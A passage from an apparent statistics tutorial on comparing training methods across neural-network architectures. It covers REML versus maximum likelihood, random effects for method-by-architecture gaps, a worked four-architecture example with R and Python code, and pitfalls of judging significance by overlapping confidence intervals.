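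Sharma also states that pairing has no downside when the correlation is zero. This is true of the variance, but pairing also reduces the degrees of freedom, which matters in a small experiment. With five pairs, the degrees of freedom fall from eight to four, and the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 2.31 to 2.78. The correlation then has to be above roughly 0.3 for pairing to narrow the interval on average. A negative correlation increases the variance.

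Measuring each run several times makes it possible to separate real differences between runs from measurement noise. Reveron-Fonseca's agents choose their actions partly at random, so the same trained agent can succeed on a map once and fail the next time. To measure this noise, Reveron-Fonseca tested each of 60 trained agents three more times with its weights unchanged. About ten paired seeds would be enough to detect a gap of 10 percentage points in the final success rate. A yes-or-no measure of whether the agent had learned the task would need about a hundred, because test noise made up 76% of that measure's variance between seeds.

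Every test of a run shares the same starting weights and data order, so repeated tests cannot separate their effects. To isolate the effect of initialisation, a team has to train more than once from the same weights, either with both methods or with one method and different data orders.

### Why maximum likelihood understates variance

The formula for b̂ requires V, which depends on variance components that a real analysis has to estimate from the scores. The likelihood measures how probable the observed scores would be for given values of the unknowns, and maximum likelihood chooses the values that make it largest. This method tends to underestimate variances, as a single cell with three runs shows.

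Suppose the scores are 71, 74 and 77. Their mean is 74, and the squared deviations are 9, 0 and 9, which add up to 18. Maximum likelihood divides by the number of scores and estimates the variance as 18/3 = 6. The usual formula divides by one less than the number of scores and gives 18/2 = 9.

The estimate of 6 tends to be too small because 74 is the value that minimizes the sum of squared deviations for these three scores. That sum is 18, whereas the sum around the true mean μ would be 18 + 3(74 − μ)². On average, the sum around the true mean is three times the variance, and the term 3(74 − μ)² is equal to the variance. The sum around 74 therefore averages twice the variance, so the right divisor is 2. More generally, in an ordinary regression with n observations and p fixed effects, the maximum-likelihood estimate averages (n − p)/n of the true variance (Harville, 1977, *Maximum Likelihood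 Approaches to Variance Component Estimation and to Related Problems*).

In a mixed model the shortfall can be large even with hundreds of runs, because the shortfall in the estimated variance between architectures depends on the number of architectures. The gaps are 3, 1, 4 and 0 points, and their squared deviations from their mean add up to 10. Maximum likelihood divides this sum by four and REML divides it by three, which leads to standard errors for δ of 0.79 and 0.91 points.

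Maximum likelihood and REML estimates differ more when there are fewer groups. *Restricted Maximum Likelihood (REML) Estimation of Variance Components in the Mixed Model* (Corbeil and Searle, 1976) includes a random factor with two levels, whose variance was 10.81 times the residual variance by maximum likelihood and 21.55 times by REML. The interaction variance, the counterpart of var(g), was zero by maximum likelihood and about a third of the residual variance by REML. JuliaStats' *A Simple, Linear, Mixed-effects Model* analyses a factory experiment on dye with six batches and five measurements of each. The variance between batches is 1,388 by maximum likelihood, and REML would give 1,764. *Derivative Computations and Robust Standard Errors for Linear Mixed Effects Models* (2016) analyses a sleep experiment with 18 people, for which both methods give the same coefficients. The squared standard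 error of the intercept is 43.99 by maximum likelihood and 46.57 by REML, which is about 18/17 times as large.

Maximum likelihood can estimate a variance more accurately than REML, even though it is more biased. Harville pointed out that its estimates have the smaller mean squared error in ordinary regression models with fewer than four fixed effects, because they vary less. A comparison of two methods has only two fixed effects. Confidence intervals are a better reason to use REML, because a variance estimate that is too small on average makes them too narrow, and the t distribution assumes the divisor n − p. Lynch and Walsh (1998) note that REML estimates still have some bias because most programs do not allow a variance estimate to fall below zero.

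### The restricted likelihood

REML avoids the problem by using only the parts of the data that do not depend on the fixed effects. These parts are error contrasts, which are combinations of scores whose expected value is zero whatever the fixed effects are. For the scores 71, 74 and 77, the second minus the first (3) and the third minus the average of the first two (4.5) are both error contrasts, because the true mean cancels out of each.

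The first contrast has 2 times the variance of a run, and the second has 1.5 times. Dividing each squared contrast by its factor gives 3²/2 = 4.5 and 4.5²/1.5 = 13.5, which add up to 18. The two contrasts are independent and have a known mean of zero, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the run variance is 18/2 = 9. Three scores with one unknown mean leave two independent contrasts, and in general n scores with p fixed-effect coefficients leave n − p. Harville notes that any such set of contrasts gives the same estimates, because the likelihoods differ only by a constant.

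Nobody needs to construct the contrasts in practice. The ordinary log-likelihood of the mixed model is

−½ [ n log 2π + log|V| + (y − Xb)′V⁻¹(y − Xb) ]

where |V| is the determinant of V, a single number that grows with the overall spread of the scores. The restricted log-likelihood is

−½ [ (n − p) log 2π + log|V| + log|X′V⁻¹X| + (y − Xb̂)′V⁻¹(y − Xb̂) ]

The new term is log|X′V⁻¹X|. The covariance matrix of b̂ is the inverse of X′V⁻¹X, so this determinant is large when the fixed effects appear to be precisely known. They appear more precisely known when the variances are small, and the term compensates by lowering the likelihood of small variances.

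For the three scores, let s be the variance of a run. Then log|V| is 3 log s, and X′V⁻¹X is 3/s. Up to constants, maximum likelihood minimises 3 log s + 18/s, which is smallest at s = 6. REML adds the term log|X′V⁻¹X|, which contributes −log s, so it minimises 2 log s + 18/s, which is smallest at s = 9.

Bates and colleagues derive the same formula in a different way, by integrating the ordinary likelihood over all possible values of b, giving each value equal weight. *Restricted maximum likelihood estimation in generalized linear mixed models* (2024) reviews several other derivations and finds that they all agree for linear mixed models. They can disagree for models of data that are not normally distributed, such as counts of correct answers, so "REML" may mean different things in different programs that fit those models.

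### Patterson, Thompson and unequal blocks

The general form of REML comes from Patterson and Thompson's *Recovery of Inter-Block Information when Block Sizes are Unequal* (1971). The title refers to agricultural trials, in which researchers divide a field into blocks of similar land and grow several crop varieties in each. Comparing varieties within a block removes differences in soil between blocks, just as comparing methods within an architecture removes the intercept a. If some blocks lack some varieties, the block totals also contain information about the varieties, but using it properly requires an estimate of the variance between blocks. Before this paper, statisticians had efficient estimates of that variance only for blocks of equal size.

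*Desert island papers* (Thompson, 2019) describes how Thompson and Desmond Patterson found REML in Edinburgh. Thompson had a background in animal breeding and Patterson in field trials, so they used different terms for the same model. Patterson thought that maximum likelihood was hard to calculate and "too clever". Thompson instead set sums of squares equal to their expected values, and the precision of the resulting estimates agreed to four figures with a formula that Patterson had published in 1964. Patterson then explained that he had based the formula on the likelihood of the error contrasts, rather than of all the data, because his former head of department, Frank Yates, would have done it that way.

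Harville credits Anderson and Bancroft (1952) and Russell and Bradley (1958) with earlier versions of the idea for particular balanced designs, and W. A. Thompson (not Robin Thompson) with extending it to all balanced designs in 1962. The R in REML can stand for "restricted" or "residual". Robin Thompson attributes the name "residual" to Terry Speed, who suggested it because the analysis uses residuals.

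### How software finds the estimates

Except in simple balanced designs, no formula gives the REML estimates directly, so the software has to search for them. For any fixed values of the variance components, the generalised least-squares formula gives the best value of b. The software can substitute this value and search over the variance components alone. This method, called profiling out b, is faster than searching over every unknown at once.

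lme4 also profiles out the residual variance. It describes each remaining variance component by the ratio of its standard deviation to that of the residual, so a model with a and g has only two numbers to search over. Bates and colleagues describe the procedure, which repeats four steps:

1. Choose trial values for the ratios.
2. Solve a set of linear equations for b̂ and for the predicted random effects. The equations penalise large random effects, which pulls the predictions towards zero.
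3. Estimate the residual variance by dividing the penalised sum of squares by n − p, or by n for maximum likelihood.
4. Calculate the restricted likelihood, and let a general-purpose optimiser use it to choose the next trial values.

The search can end at a ratio of exactly zero, in which case the fit is singular. When the search ends, the program reports b̂ at the best ratios, with standard errors from the matrix (X′V⁻¹X)⁻¹.

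*Motivating REML via Prediction-Error Covariances in EM Updates for Linear Mixed Models* (Karl, 2026) uses a slower algorithm that makes the difference between maximum likelihood and REML easier to see. The algorithm alternates between estimating the effects and updating the variances. For any given variances, both methods solve the same equations for b and u. They differ only in the variance update, which has to allow for error in the predicted random effects. Maximum likelihood calculates that error as if b were known, whereas REML includes the uncertainty in b.

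The coding of x can change the model without warning. By default, lme4 estimates a correlation between the intercept and the slope of a random effect, here a and g. With few architectures, an analyst may fix this correlation at zero to simplify the model. This assumes that both methods' scores vary equally across architectures if x is coded as +½ and −½, but that scores vary more for the method coded 1 if x is coded as 1 and 0. Bates and colleagues warn about this problem in general terms and advise fixing the correlation at zero only when the zero point of x is meaningful.

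### Comparing fits with different fixed effects

Restricted likelihoods are not suitable for deciding whether an additional fixed effect, such as network size, improves a model's fit. The error contrasts have to cancel the fixed effects, so a model with another fixed effect uses different contrasts and has one fewer of them. The two models' restricted likelihoods are therefore calculated from different data.

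Even changing the units of a predictor changes the restricted log-likelihood. Coding the methods as +1 and −1 instead of +½ and −½ halves the coefficient and leaves every fitted score the same. But it also multiplies the determinant of X′V⁻¹X by four, which lowers the restricted log-likelihood by ½ log 4, or 0.69. The ordinary log-likelihood does not change.

*Linear mixed models*, from the documentation of the Python package PyMixEF, recommends maximum likelihood for comparing models with different fixed effects and REML for estimating variances when the fixed effects stay the same. An analyst who needs both can choose the fixed effects by maximum likelihood, then refit the chosen model by REML to get the standard errors.

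### Are architectures fixed or random?

When every cell has the same number of runs, the choice that matters is whether to treat g as random. Treating the intercepts a as fixed or random doesn't change the estimate of δ or its standard error, because the intercepts cancel out of each gap.

The lecture notes *Linear Mixed Models* contain an industrial example in which six workers each used three machines, with three productivity scores for every combination. Machines correspond to training methods, workers to architectures and repeated scores to runs. An F statistic compares the differences between the machines' averages with the noise. If the workers are treated as fixed effects, the noise is the variation between repeated scores of one worker on one machine, and F is 949. If they are treated as random effects, the noise also includes how much the differences between machines vary from worker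 to worker, and F falls to 20.6. The machines clearly differ in both analyses, but a smaller difference could have been significant only in the fixed-effects analysis.

The main reason to treat architectures as random is that most readers want to use a method on a network outside the study. *LMEMs for post-hoc analysis of HPO Benchmarking* treats benchmarks as random, which similarly suits readers with a new benchmark.

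Architecture can be called a fixed or a random factor under the usual definitions. According to JuliaStats, a factor is fixed if its set of levels is fixed and reproducible, and random if the observed levels are a random sample from a larger set. In its example of school test scores, data from another district would add new students but no new genders, so students are random and gender is fixed. Architecture fits the first definition because anyone can rebuild a standard network exactly, and the second because a larger study would include new networks.

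The chosen architectures are also seldom a random sample. Teams pick networks that are popular, take little compute to train or have ready-made code, and there is no list of all architectures to draw from. A method developed on popular networks may have a larger advantage there than elsewhere, and no standard error accounts for this. The networks are often related too. Three sizes of one design will probably show similar gaps, so they provide less information than three unrelated networks. Reveron-Fonseca's maps are much closer to a random sample, because a program generates each one from a number and can produce as many as needed. Reveron-Fonseca adds the variation between maps to the uncertainty only for claims about new maps.

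One possible reply is that the population can be imaginary. *Mixed and Hierarchical Models* suggests treating counties as a sample from the process that generates county incomes every year, even though the survey covers all of them. Architectures could likewise be a sample of what researchers tend to design. But this works only if future architectures resemble past ones. A design that differs from earlier ones as much as the transformer did may fall outside the population.

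If a paper makes a claim about architectures in general, the lack of random sampling is still a weak argument for treating them as fixed. A fixed analysis assumes that a new architecture adds no uncertainty, which is a stronger assumption than random sampling. A random-effects interval is better, but it's safest to treat its width as a minimum, since it leaves out any bias in the choice of architectures. If a paper makes claims only about the architectures it tested, treating them as fixed is correct and requires no assumption about sampling. With only two or three architectures, the estimate of var(g) has only one or two degrees of freedom, and listing the gap on each architecture is more informative than any interval for the average.

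## A worked comparison of two methods on four architectures

Leaving the method-by-architecture effect out of a mixed model can make a p-value about 200 times smaller without changing the estimated difference between the methods. We can see how this happens by working through a small invented data set by hand.

A team trains four architectures with methods A and B. Each combination of architecture and method has five runs, and each run has its own starting weights. The mean accuracies, in per cent, are as follows.

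| Architecture | Method A | Method B | Gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 73 | 3 |
| 2 | 78 | 79 | 1 |
| 3 | 74 | 78 | 4 |
| 4 | 82 | 82 | 0 |
| Mean | 76 | 78 | 2 |

The standard deviation within every cell is 1.5 points. Five runs have this standard deviation if one is at the cell mean, two are 1.5 points below it and two are 1.5 points above it, so the first cell could contain 68.5, 68.5, 70, 71.5 and 71.5. Readers can check every figure below by entering 40 scores built this way. Method B has the higher mean here, so the gap is B minus A, the reverse of δ in the model equations above.

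### Splitting the variation into mean squares

Both fits come from the same four sums of squares. Each one adds up squared deviations over all 40 runs.

- **Architecture.** The four architectures average 71.5, 78.5, 76 and 82 over both methods, which is −5.5, 1.5, −1 and 5 points from the overall mean of 77. The squares add up to 58.5. Each average covers ten runs, so the sum of squares is 585.
- **Method.** The method means of 76 and 78 are each one point from 77, and each covers 20 runs, which gives 40.
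- **Method by architecture.** If the gap were two points everywhere, architecture 1 would average 70.5 with A and 72.5 with B. The actual means are 70 and 73, so both are off by 0.5. The cell means are off by 0.5, 1 and 1 on the other three architectures. The squares add up to 5 over the eight cells, and with five runs per cell the sum is 25.
- **Within cells.** Each of the eight cells has a variance of 2.25 on four degrees of freedom, which gives 72.

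Dividing a sum of squares by its degrees of freedom gives a mean square.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 585 | 3 | 195 |
| Method | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Method by architecture | 25 | 3 | 8.33 |
| Within cells | 72 | 32 | 2.25 |

If the gaps differed only because of random variation between runs, the last two mean squares would estimate the same variance and usually be similar. Here the first is 3.7 times the second, and chance alone would produce a ratio that large only about 2% of the time. The true gap therefore probably varies between architectures.

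### Model one: an intercept for each architecture

The first model has a fixed effect for method and a random intercept for architecture. It does not let the gap between methods vary by architecture, so any such variation goes into the residual along with the differences between runs. The residual variance is (25 + 72)/(3 + 32) = 97/35, or about 2.77.

Each method's mean is taken over 20 runs, and the architecture intercepts cancel out of the difference. The standard error is therefore √(2.77/20 + 2.77/20) = 0.526 points, and t is 2/0.526 = 3.80. With 35 degrees of freedom, p is about 0.0006. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.03, so the interval runs from 0.9 to 3.1 points.

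### Model two: a gap that varies between architectures

The second model adds the method-by-architecture effect. The estimated difference is still 2.0 points, but its standard error now uses the mean square for method by architecture, because that includes both the random variation between runs and the real variation in the difference across architectures. The standard error is √(8.33/20 + 8.33/20) = 0.91 points.

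That mean square has only three degrees of freedom. With t = 2/0.91 = 2.19, p is about 0.12. The multiplier rises to 3.18, and the interval runs from −0.9 to 4.9 points. The interval is 2.7 times as wide as in model one because the standard error is 1.7 times as large and the multiplier is also larger.

A t-test on the four gaps gives the same result. The squared deviations of the gaps (3, 1, 4 and 0) from their mean add up to 10, so the standard deviation is √(10/3) = 1.83 and the standard error of the mean is 1.83/√4 = 0.91, with three degrees of freedom. For this comparison, the experiment counts as four observations under model two, although the team trained 40 networks.

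The match is exact because every cell has the same number of runs and the estimate of var(g) is above zero. If the mean square for method by architecture had been below 2.25, REML would have estimated var(g) as zero. The fit would then be singular, and model two would give the same standard error as model one. The t-test on the gaps would still have three degrees of freedom.

A team that intends to run a paired t-test can easily fit model one by mistake. UCSD Psychology's *Within-Subject Designs* states that a random-intercept model with two conditions is equivalent to a paired t-test. This is true if each subject has one score per condition, so the formula for model one gives p = 0.12 when fitted to the eight cell means, but p = 0.0006 when fitted to all 40 runs. The page's demonstration compares the weights of male and female penguins, with an intercept for each species. It uses many birds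 per species, so its test resembles model one.

### Which question each model answers

Model two treats the four architectures as a sample from a population and estimates the average gap over that population. The interval includes zero, so the data do not rule out that A is slightly better on average. They are also consistent with an advantage of almost five points for B, so they do not show that the methods are equal.

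Model one assumes that the gap is the same on every architecture. If that were true, the result would also apply to new architectures. The gaps here appear to vary, so p = 0.0006 is only a rough test of the narrower claim that B is better on average over these four architectures. An ordinary regression that treats architectures and their gaps as fixed gives a more exact test. Its noise is the variation within cells alone, which gives a standard error of √(2.25/20 + 2.25/20) = 0.47, an interval from 1.0 to 3.0 points, and p of about 0.0002. B very probably has the higher average on these four architectures, but it is uncertain whether that extends to others.

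Singmann and Kellen (2019), in *An Introduction to Mixed Models for Experimental Psychology*, describe the problem with model one in terms of dependence. In their example, a hard task slows some participants more than others. We can then partly predict the differences between a participant's pairs of responses from the difference in one pair, and a random intercept does not account for this. Similarly, if one B run beats one A run by four points on architecture 3, other pairs on that architecture will probably show a large gap too. Singmann and Kellen also remark that the means show whether two conditions differ in one particular sample of participants, so nobody needs a test for that. This doesn't fully apply to neural networks, because a team can retrain the same four architectures with new seeds and get different means.

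The same widening occurs in real data. Theoretical Ecology's *Linear mixed models* analyses the exam scores of 4,059 students in 65 London schools, with an earlier reading test as a predictor. When only the intercept varies between schools, the coefficient of the reading test is 0.559 with a standard error of 0.012. When the slope also varies, the coefficient is 0.553 with a standard error of 0.020. The effect is large and there are 65 schools, so the conclusion hardly changes. With four architectures and a two-point gap, whether the result is significant depends on the choice of model.

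A forecast for one new architecture needs a wider interval than either model gives. If the team trains a fifth architecture five times with each method, a 95% prediction interval for the gap it will observe is 2 ± 3.18 × 1.83 × √(1 + 1/4), or −4.5 to 8.5 points. Someone who plans to use B on a single new network faces this uncertainty, even if B is better on average.

Some software can choose between the two models automatically. Kuznetsova, Brockhoff and Christensen (2017), in *lmerTest Package*, describe a function that removes random effects one at a time when their p-value is above 0.1. They hope it will lead inexperienced users to try richer models than they otherwise would, which is a reasonable aim. In their example, eight trained assessors rated the pictures on three television sets. The effect that let differences between sets vary from assessor to assessor had p = 0.095, so it narrowly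 stayed in the model. Without it, the comparison of sets would have had 152 degrees of freedom instead of 14. The same kind of test on the invented data gives p = 0.07, which is also close to the cutoff. It is safer to choose the model based on the research question, because a large p-value from four architectures is weak evidence that the gap is constant.

### Formulas in R and Python

Suppose the table `runs` has one row per run, with columns for score, method and architecture. In R, the formulas for lme4's `lmer` function are:

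```
# Model one
lmer(score ~ method + (1 | architecture), data = runs)

# Model two
lmer(score ~ method + (1 | architecture)
           + (1 | architecture:method), data = runs)
```

The term `(1 | architecture:method)` gives each of the eight cells its own random draw. Bates and colleagues list `(1 | architecture/method)` as shorthand for both random terms.

A second version of model two uses a random slope, `(method | architecture)`. It has one more variance parameter because it allows scores to vary more across architectures with one method than with the other. In these data the estimated variances are 26.2 for method A and 13.6 for method B, but the estimated gap, its standard error and its degrees of freedom do not change. A third version has been possible since lme4 2.0-1 (2026), which lets users specify the form of the covariance matrix. Following the pattern in lme4's *Covariance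 Structures*, an analyst can write `cs(0 + method | architecture, hom = TRUE)`. This is the same model as the two random intercepts, but it reports one standard deviation for both methods (4.46 points) and their correlation across architectures (0.94).

The Python package statsmodels has an equivalent function:

```
# Model one
smf.mixedlm("score ~ method", runs, groups="architecture")

# Model two
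smf.mixedlm("score ~ method", runs, groups="architecture",
            re_formula="1",
            vc_formula={"cell": "0 + C(method)"})
```

Each call only defines a model, and adding `.fit()` estimates it. `re_formula="1"` adds the architecture intercept, and the `vc_formula` entry adds one draw per cell. The statsmodels documentation instructs users to begin such an entry with `0 +`, because otherwise it would include an extra overall intercept. Python users can also run `lmer` itself through pymer4, which passes the same formulas to R.

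### Reading the output line by line

With lmerTest loaded, R's summary of model two contains these lines, here slightly shortened and rounded:

```
Linear mixed model fit by REML.
t-tests use Satterthwaite's method
REML criterion at convergence: 162.0

Random effects:
 Groups              Name        Variance Std.Dev.
 architecture:method (Intercept)   1.217    1.103
 architecture        (Intercept)  18.667    4.320
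 Residual                          2.250    1.500
Number of obs: 40, groups:
 architecture:method, 8; architecture, 4

Fixed effects:
            Estimate Std. Error   df  t value Pr(>|t|)
(Intercept)   76.000      2.255  3.26   33.71   <0.001
methodB        2.000      0.913  3.00    2.19    0.116

Correlation of Fixed Effects:
        (Intr)
methodB -0.202
```

The **REML criterion** is −2 times the restricted log-likelihood, so lower values mean a closer fit. Model one has a criterion of 165.3, which is useful only for comparison with other models that have the same fixed effects.

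**Variance components.** The residual variance of 2.25 is the variance within cells. The cell variance of 1.217 comes from the mean squares as (8.33 − 2.25)/5, with 5 runs per cell. A gap contains two cell draws, so var(g) is twice the cell variance, or 2.43. Its square root is 1.56, so the true gap on an architecture typically differs from the average gap by about 1.6 points. The architecture variance, (195 − 8.33)/10 = 18.67, is by far the largest component but doesn't affect the comparison of methods.

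**Number of observations and groups.** This line shows whether the software has read the design correctly. There should be 40 runs, eight cells and four architectures. In the London exam data, schools reuse student numbers, so a crossed formula wrongly gives 650 students, while a nested formula gives 4,055. A team that reuses seed numbers across architectures can catch the same mistake here.

The intercept estimate of 76 is the mean of method A. Its p-value tests the hypothesis that this mean is zero, which nobody believes. Its standard error of 2.26 is much larger than that of the gap between the methods because it includes the differences between architectures. This is one reason separate intervals for the two methods are a poor way to judge the gap.

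The **methodB** row gives the gap between method B and the reference level, A. R names the row by joining the variable's name to the level. The estimate is 2.0 points with a standard error of 0.913. Dividing them gives t = 2.19, which on three degrees of freedom gives p = 0.116. If the average gap in the population of architectures were zero, about 12% of experiments like this one would give a t value at least this far from zero.

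The correlation of fixed effects, −0.202, means that if chance makes the estimate for method A too high, the estimated gap will tend to be too low. It does not describe a relationship between the methods' scores.

The summary does not contain a confidence interval, so the analyst has to calculate 2 ± 3.18 × 0.913 separately.

lme4 by itself prints t but neither the degrees of freedom nor p. As Kuznetsova and colleagues explain, the exact distribution of t is generally unknown for a mixed model, so any p-value relies on an approximation or a simulation. Satterthwaite's method finds the t distribution whose degrees of freedom best match the uncertainty in the estimated standard error. In a balanced design, this gives the number from the table of mean squares. The study of television sets had 192 scores, but its comparison of three sets has (3 − 1) × (8 − 1) = 14 degrees of freedom because there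 were eight assessors. Users of lme4 2.0 need a recent lmerTest, since lmerTest's *NEWS* (2026) lists support for it from version 3.2-0.

The degrees-of-freedom column is the most useful one for spotting a model that counts the wrong unit. In another of Kuznetsova and colleagues' examples, 103 consumers rated 12 types of carrot, and the analysis used 1,233 ratings. The effect of sweetness on preference has only 10.9 degrees of freedom because sweetness differs only between the 12 types. If the method row in the invented example showed 35 degrees of freedom, the analysis would have treated runs rather than architectures as the evidence about new architectures.

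Output from Python's statsmodels needs more care. The sample output in *Linear Mixed Effects Models* labels the residual variance "Scale" and the variance between groups "Group Var". Its fixed effects have a z column where lmerTest has t, and the p-values come from the normal distribution. This makes little difference in that example, which has 861 measurements of 72 pigs, but a large difference with four architectures. For model two, the same estimate and standard error give z = 2.19, p = 0.03 and an interval from 0.2 to 3.8 points, so the result is significant in statsmodels but not in lmerTest. Using the normal distribution ignores the uncertainty in the crucial variance, which is estimated from only four gaps. An analyst who uses statsmodels can take the estimate and standard error from its output and calculate the t interval by hand.

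### How coding and interactions change the coefficient

Software has to turn the labels A and B into numbers before it can fit a model. The choice of numbers changes the intercept and the coefficient but not the fitted means. The table shows the results for model two.

| Value for A | Value for B | Intercept | Coefficient | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 76 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.12 |
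| −½ | +½ | 77 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| +½ | −½ | 77 | −2 | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| +1 | −1 | 77 | −1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The first row uses treatment coding, R's default, which takes the alphabetically first level as the reference. The last row uses sum coding, in which the intercept is the grand mean and each coefficient is a deviation from it, according to a summary by bossanova, a Python package for regression models. Here method A is one point below the grand mean of 77, so its coefficient is −1. With two methods, the gap between them is twice the size of the coefficient, as Singmann and Kellen point out for their own +1 and −1 coding. Someone who reads the −1 as the gap would report half the real difference, with an interval half as wide as it should be. The p-value would not reveal this mistake, because it is the same in every row.

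The coding matters more when the model contains an interaction, a term that lets the gap depend on another variable. If the team wants results for these four architectures only, it can fit the ordinary regression `score ~ method * architecture`. With treatment coding, the `methodB` row then shows the gap on the reference architecture instead of the average gap. If architecture 1 is the reference, that gap is 3.0 points with p = 0.003. If the fourth architecture were the reference because its name came first in the alphabet, the same row would show a gap of zero with p = 1. The interaction rows show how the gap on each other architecture differs from the gap on the reference. With architecture 1 as the reference, they are −2, 1 and −3, and adding them to 3 gives gaps of 1, 4 and 0. If both variables have sum coding instead, the method coefficient is again half the average gap.

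An interaction with a numerical variable causes a similar problem. Suppose the four networks have 20, 40, 10 and 50 million parameters. The gaps follow the line 5 − 0.1 × size exactly, with size in millions. In a model with `method * size`, the coefficient of method would be 5 points, which is the predicted gap for a network with no parameters. If we subtract the mean size of 30 million from every size before fitting, the coefficient becomes 2 points, the predicted gap for a network of average size. The slope stays at −0.1.

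An analyst can avoid most of these errors by using a function that computes the difference between the methods' means directly. In R, lmerTest's `difflsmeans` function estimates this difference, averaged equally over the levels of any other categorical variable, and prints its 95% interval. The `emmeans` package does the same with `pairs(emmeans(m, ~ method), infer = c(TRUE, TRUE))`, where `m` is the fitted model and `infer` requests both the interval and the p-value. Both report a two-point gap whichever coding the analyst used, though its sign depends on which method comes first.

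## What overlapping confidence intervals show, for two methods and for many

Papers that compare training methods usually give one confidence interval per method, and many readers check whether the intervals overlap. In a single comparison, if the intervals are based on the right unit of replication and don't overlap, it is sound to conclude that the methods differ. Concluding from overlap that there is no difference is often wrong and can hide real improvements. In tables of many methods, there is also a risk that some gaps will look significant by chance.

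### Why significant differences can have overlapping intervals

Suppose two methods have standard errors SE₁ and SE₂, based on enough runs for the multiplier to be 1.96. Their 95% intervals overlap when the gap between the means is smaller than

1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂)

A test of the difference between independent means instead compares the gap with

1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The second threshold is always lower, for the same reason that the longest side of a right-angled triangle is shorter than the other two sides together. A gap that falls between the two thresholds is significant even though the intervals overlap. When the standard errors are equal, a gap is significant once it reaches 2.77 standard errors, but the intervals don't separate until it reaches 3.92. Intervals that just touch correspond to z = 3.92/√2 = 2.77 and a p-value of about 0.006, so a reader who requires the intervals to separate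 is applying a much stricter test than p < 0.05.

The overlap method errs only by missing significant differences. The standard error of a difference can't exceed SE₁ + SE₂, however the two estimates are correlated, so 95% intervals that don't overlap imply a significant difference. *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap* (Schenker and Gentleman, 2001) draws the same conclusion for independent estimates and advises against using the method for formal testing unless the analyst knows its deficiencies and lacks the information for a better test.

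Ryan and Leadbetter (2002) give an example from a survey about bicycle helmets in *On The Misuse Of Confidence Intervals For Two Means*. About 67% of pupils in grades 4 to 6 agreed that children must wear helmets, compared with 42% in grades 7 and 8. The two confidence intervals overlapped between 59.0% and 59.3%, but the p-value for the difference was 0.0099.

The stricter threshold makes real differences harder to find. A true gap that the ordinary test would detect in 80% of experiments would separate two equally wide 95% intervals in only 51%. With few runs, the overlap method misses an even wider range of gaps. In the opening example, with five runs per method and standard errors of 1.0 point, a gap would be significant from 3.3 points, but the intervals would overlap up to 5.6 points, partly because each interval has only four degrees of freedom while the test of the difference has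 eight.

The mistake occurs in machine learning too. *Comparison of classifiers in challenge scheme* (2023) states that overlap "is enough to conclude that there is no significant difference". Its two leading teams had intervals of 0.686 to 0.744 and 0.674 to 0.731 on F1, a measure of classification quality. If the two scores were independent, z would be about 0.6, so the ordinary test would also find no significant difference. But the paper also suggests that the two teams' scores would probably be the same in the wider population, which neither the overlap nor the test shows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a non-significant result with a wide interval may only mean that the researchers trained too few runs.

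Judging by overlap can also make experiments seem to need more runs than they do. *Position* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning benchmarks, treats overlapping intervals as a failure to identify significant differences, and estimates that detecting such differences could take hundreds to thousands of seeds per algorithm and task. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so separating two equally wide intervals takes about twice as many runs as making the same difference significant. The estimate is therefore too high to the extent that it depends on overlap.

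Researchers have known about this problem for decades. Cumming (2008) reports in *Inference by eye* that Schenker and Gentleman found more than 60 articles in health journals that used the overlap rule. In November 2026, the mistake was still common enough for Fisher to warn a journal's authors against it in *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*.

### Reading overlap more accurately

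Cumming gives a rule for estimating p from a figure alone. An interval has two arms, one on each side of the mean. If two independent 95% intervals overlap by no more than about half the average length of an arm, p is about 0.05 or less. If they just touch, p is about 0.01 or less. The rule works reasonably well when each mean comes from at least ten observations and neither interval is more than twice as wide as the other. Many training experiments have fewer runs. With five per method, the difference is significant even when the intervals overlap by about 80% of an arm.

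Another solution is to draw shorter intervals that touch when p is 0.05. With equal standard errors, the means are then 2.77 standard errors apart, so each arm should be half as long, or 1.39 standard errors. This is an 83.4% confidence interval, usually rounded to 84%. MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checked the rule by repeatedly drawing two samples from the same skewed population. In a typical case, the 84% intervals overlapped in 95.4% of pairs, close to the intended 95%. The 95% intervals overlapped in 99.5%, so they would have given a false positive in about one pair in 200.

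The 84% rule requires similar standard errors. If one is three times the other, about 7.6% of comparisons between equal means will produce intervals that do not overlap. Cumming objects that readers are so used to 95% intervals that they are likely to mistake 84% intervals for them.

Paired runs are a more serious problem. If two methods share seeds or architectures, their means have a correlation r, and the squared standard error of the difference is

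SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

If two estimates have equal standard errors and correlation r, their intervals just touch at p = 0.05 when each arm is 1.39 × √(1 − r) standard errors long, compared with 1.39 when the estimates are uncorrelated. For r = 0.5, that is a 67% interval. Over the range of correlations in Sharma's simulated economy, 0.68 to 0.99, the required confidence level would fall from 57% to 11%. If a team drew 84% intervals for these runs, the intervals could overlap for most of the significant differences. Armstrong and Poirier show in *Supplementary Information* that at r = 0.95, two 95% intervals can share more than 80% of their length even though the difference is significant.

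Afshartous and Preston (2010), in *Confidence intervals for dependent data*, extended the method to correlated means and unequal variances. But with many methods in a figure, each pair may then need a different confidence level. Armstrong and Poirier (2025), in *Decoupling Visualization and Testing when Presenting Confidence Intervals*, therefore recommend testing every pair first, then searching for a confidence level at which the overlaps agree with the tests. In a published political experiment with 30 comparisons of interest, the overlaps of 95% intervals disagreed with the tests for seven, while any level from 81.7% to 86.3% gave agreement on all 30. Sometimes no single level works for every pair, and the analyst can then mark the exceptions.

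Mathieu (2025), in *Visual tests using several safe confidence intervals*, designed intervals for comparing learning algorithms by eye. Scores must lie within known limits but need not be normally distributed. In one version, a team adds runs until the intervals either separate or overlap and together span less than a width fixed in advance, so overlap alone is not enough to treat two methods as equal.

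None of this is necessary if the individual scores are available. Ryan and Leadbetter recommend calculating the interval for the difference and checking whether it includes zero. For paired runs, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests subtracting the scores within each pair and then using the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed pairs and measures how much the mean difference varies.

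### Two nearly identical intervals from four architectures

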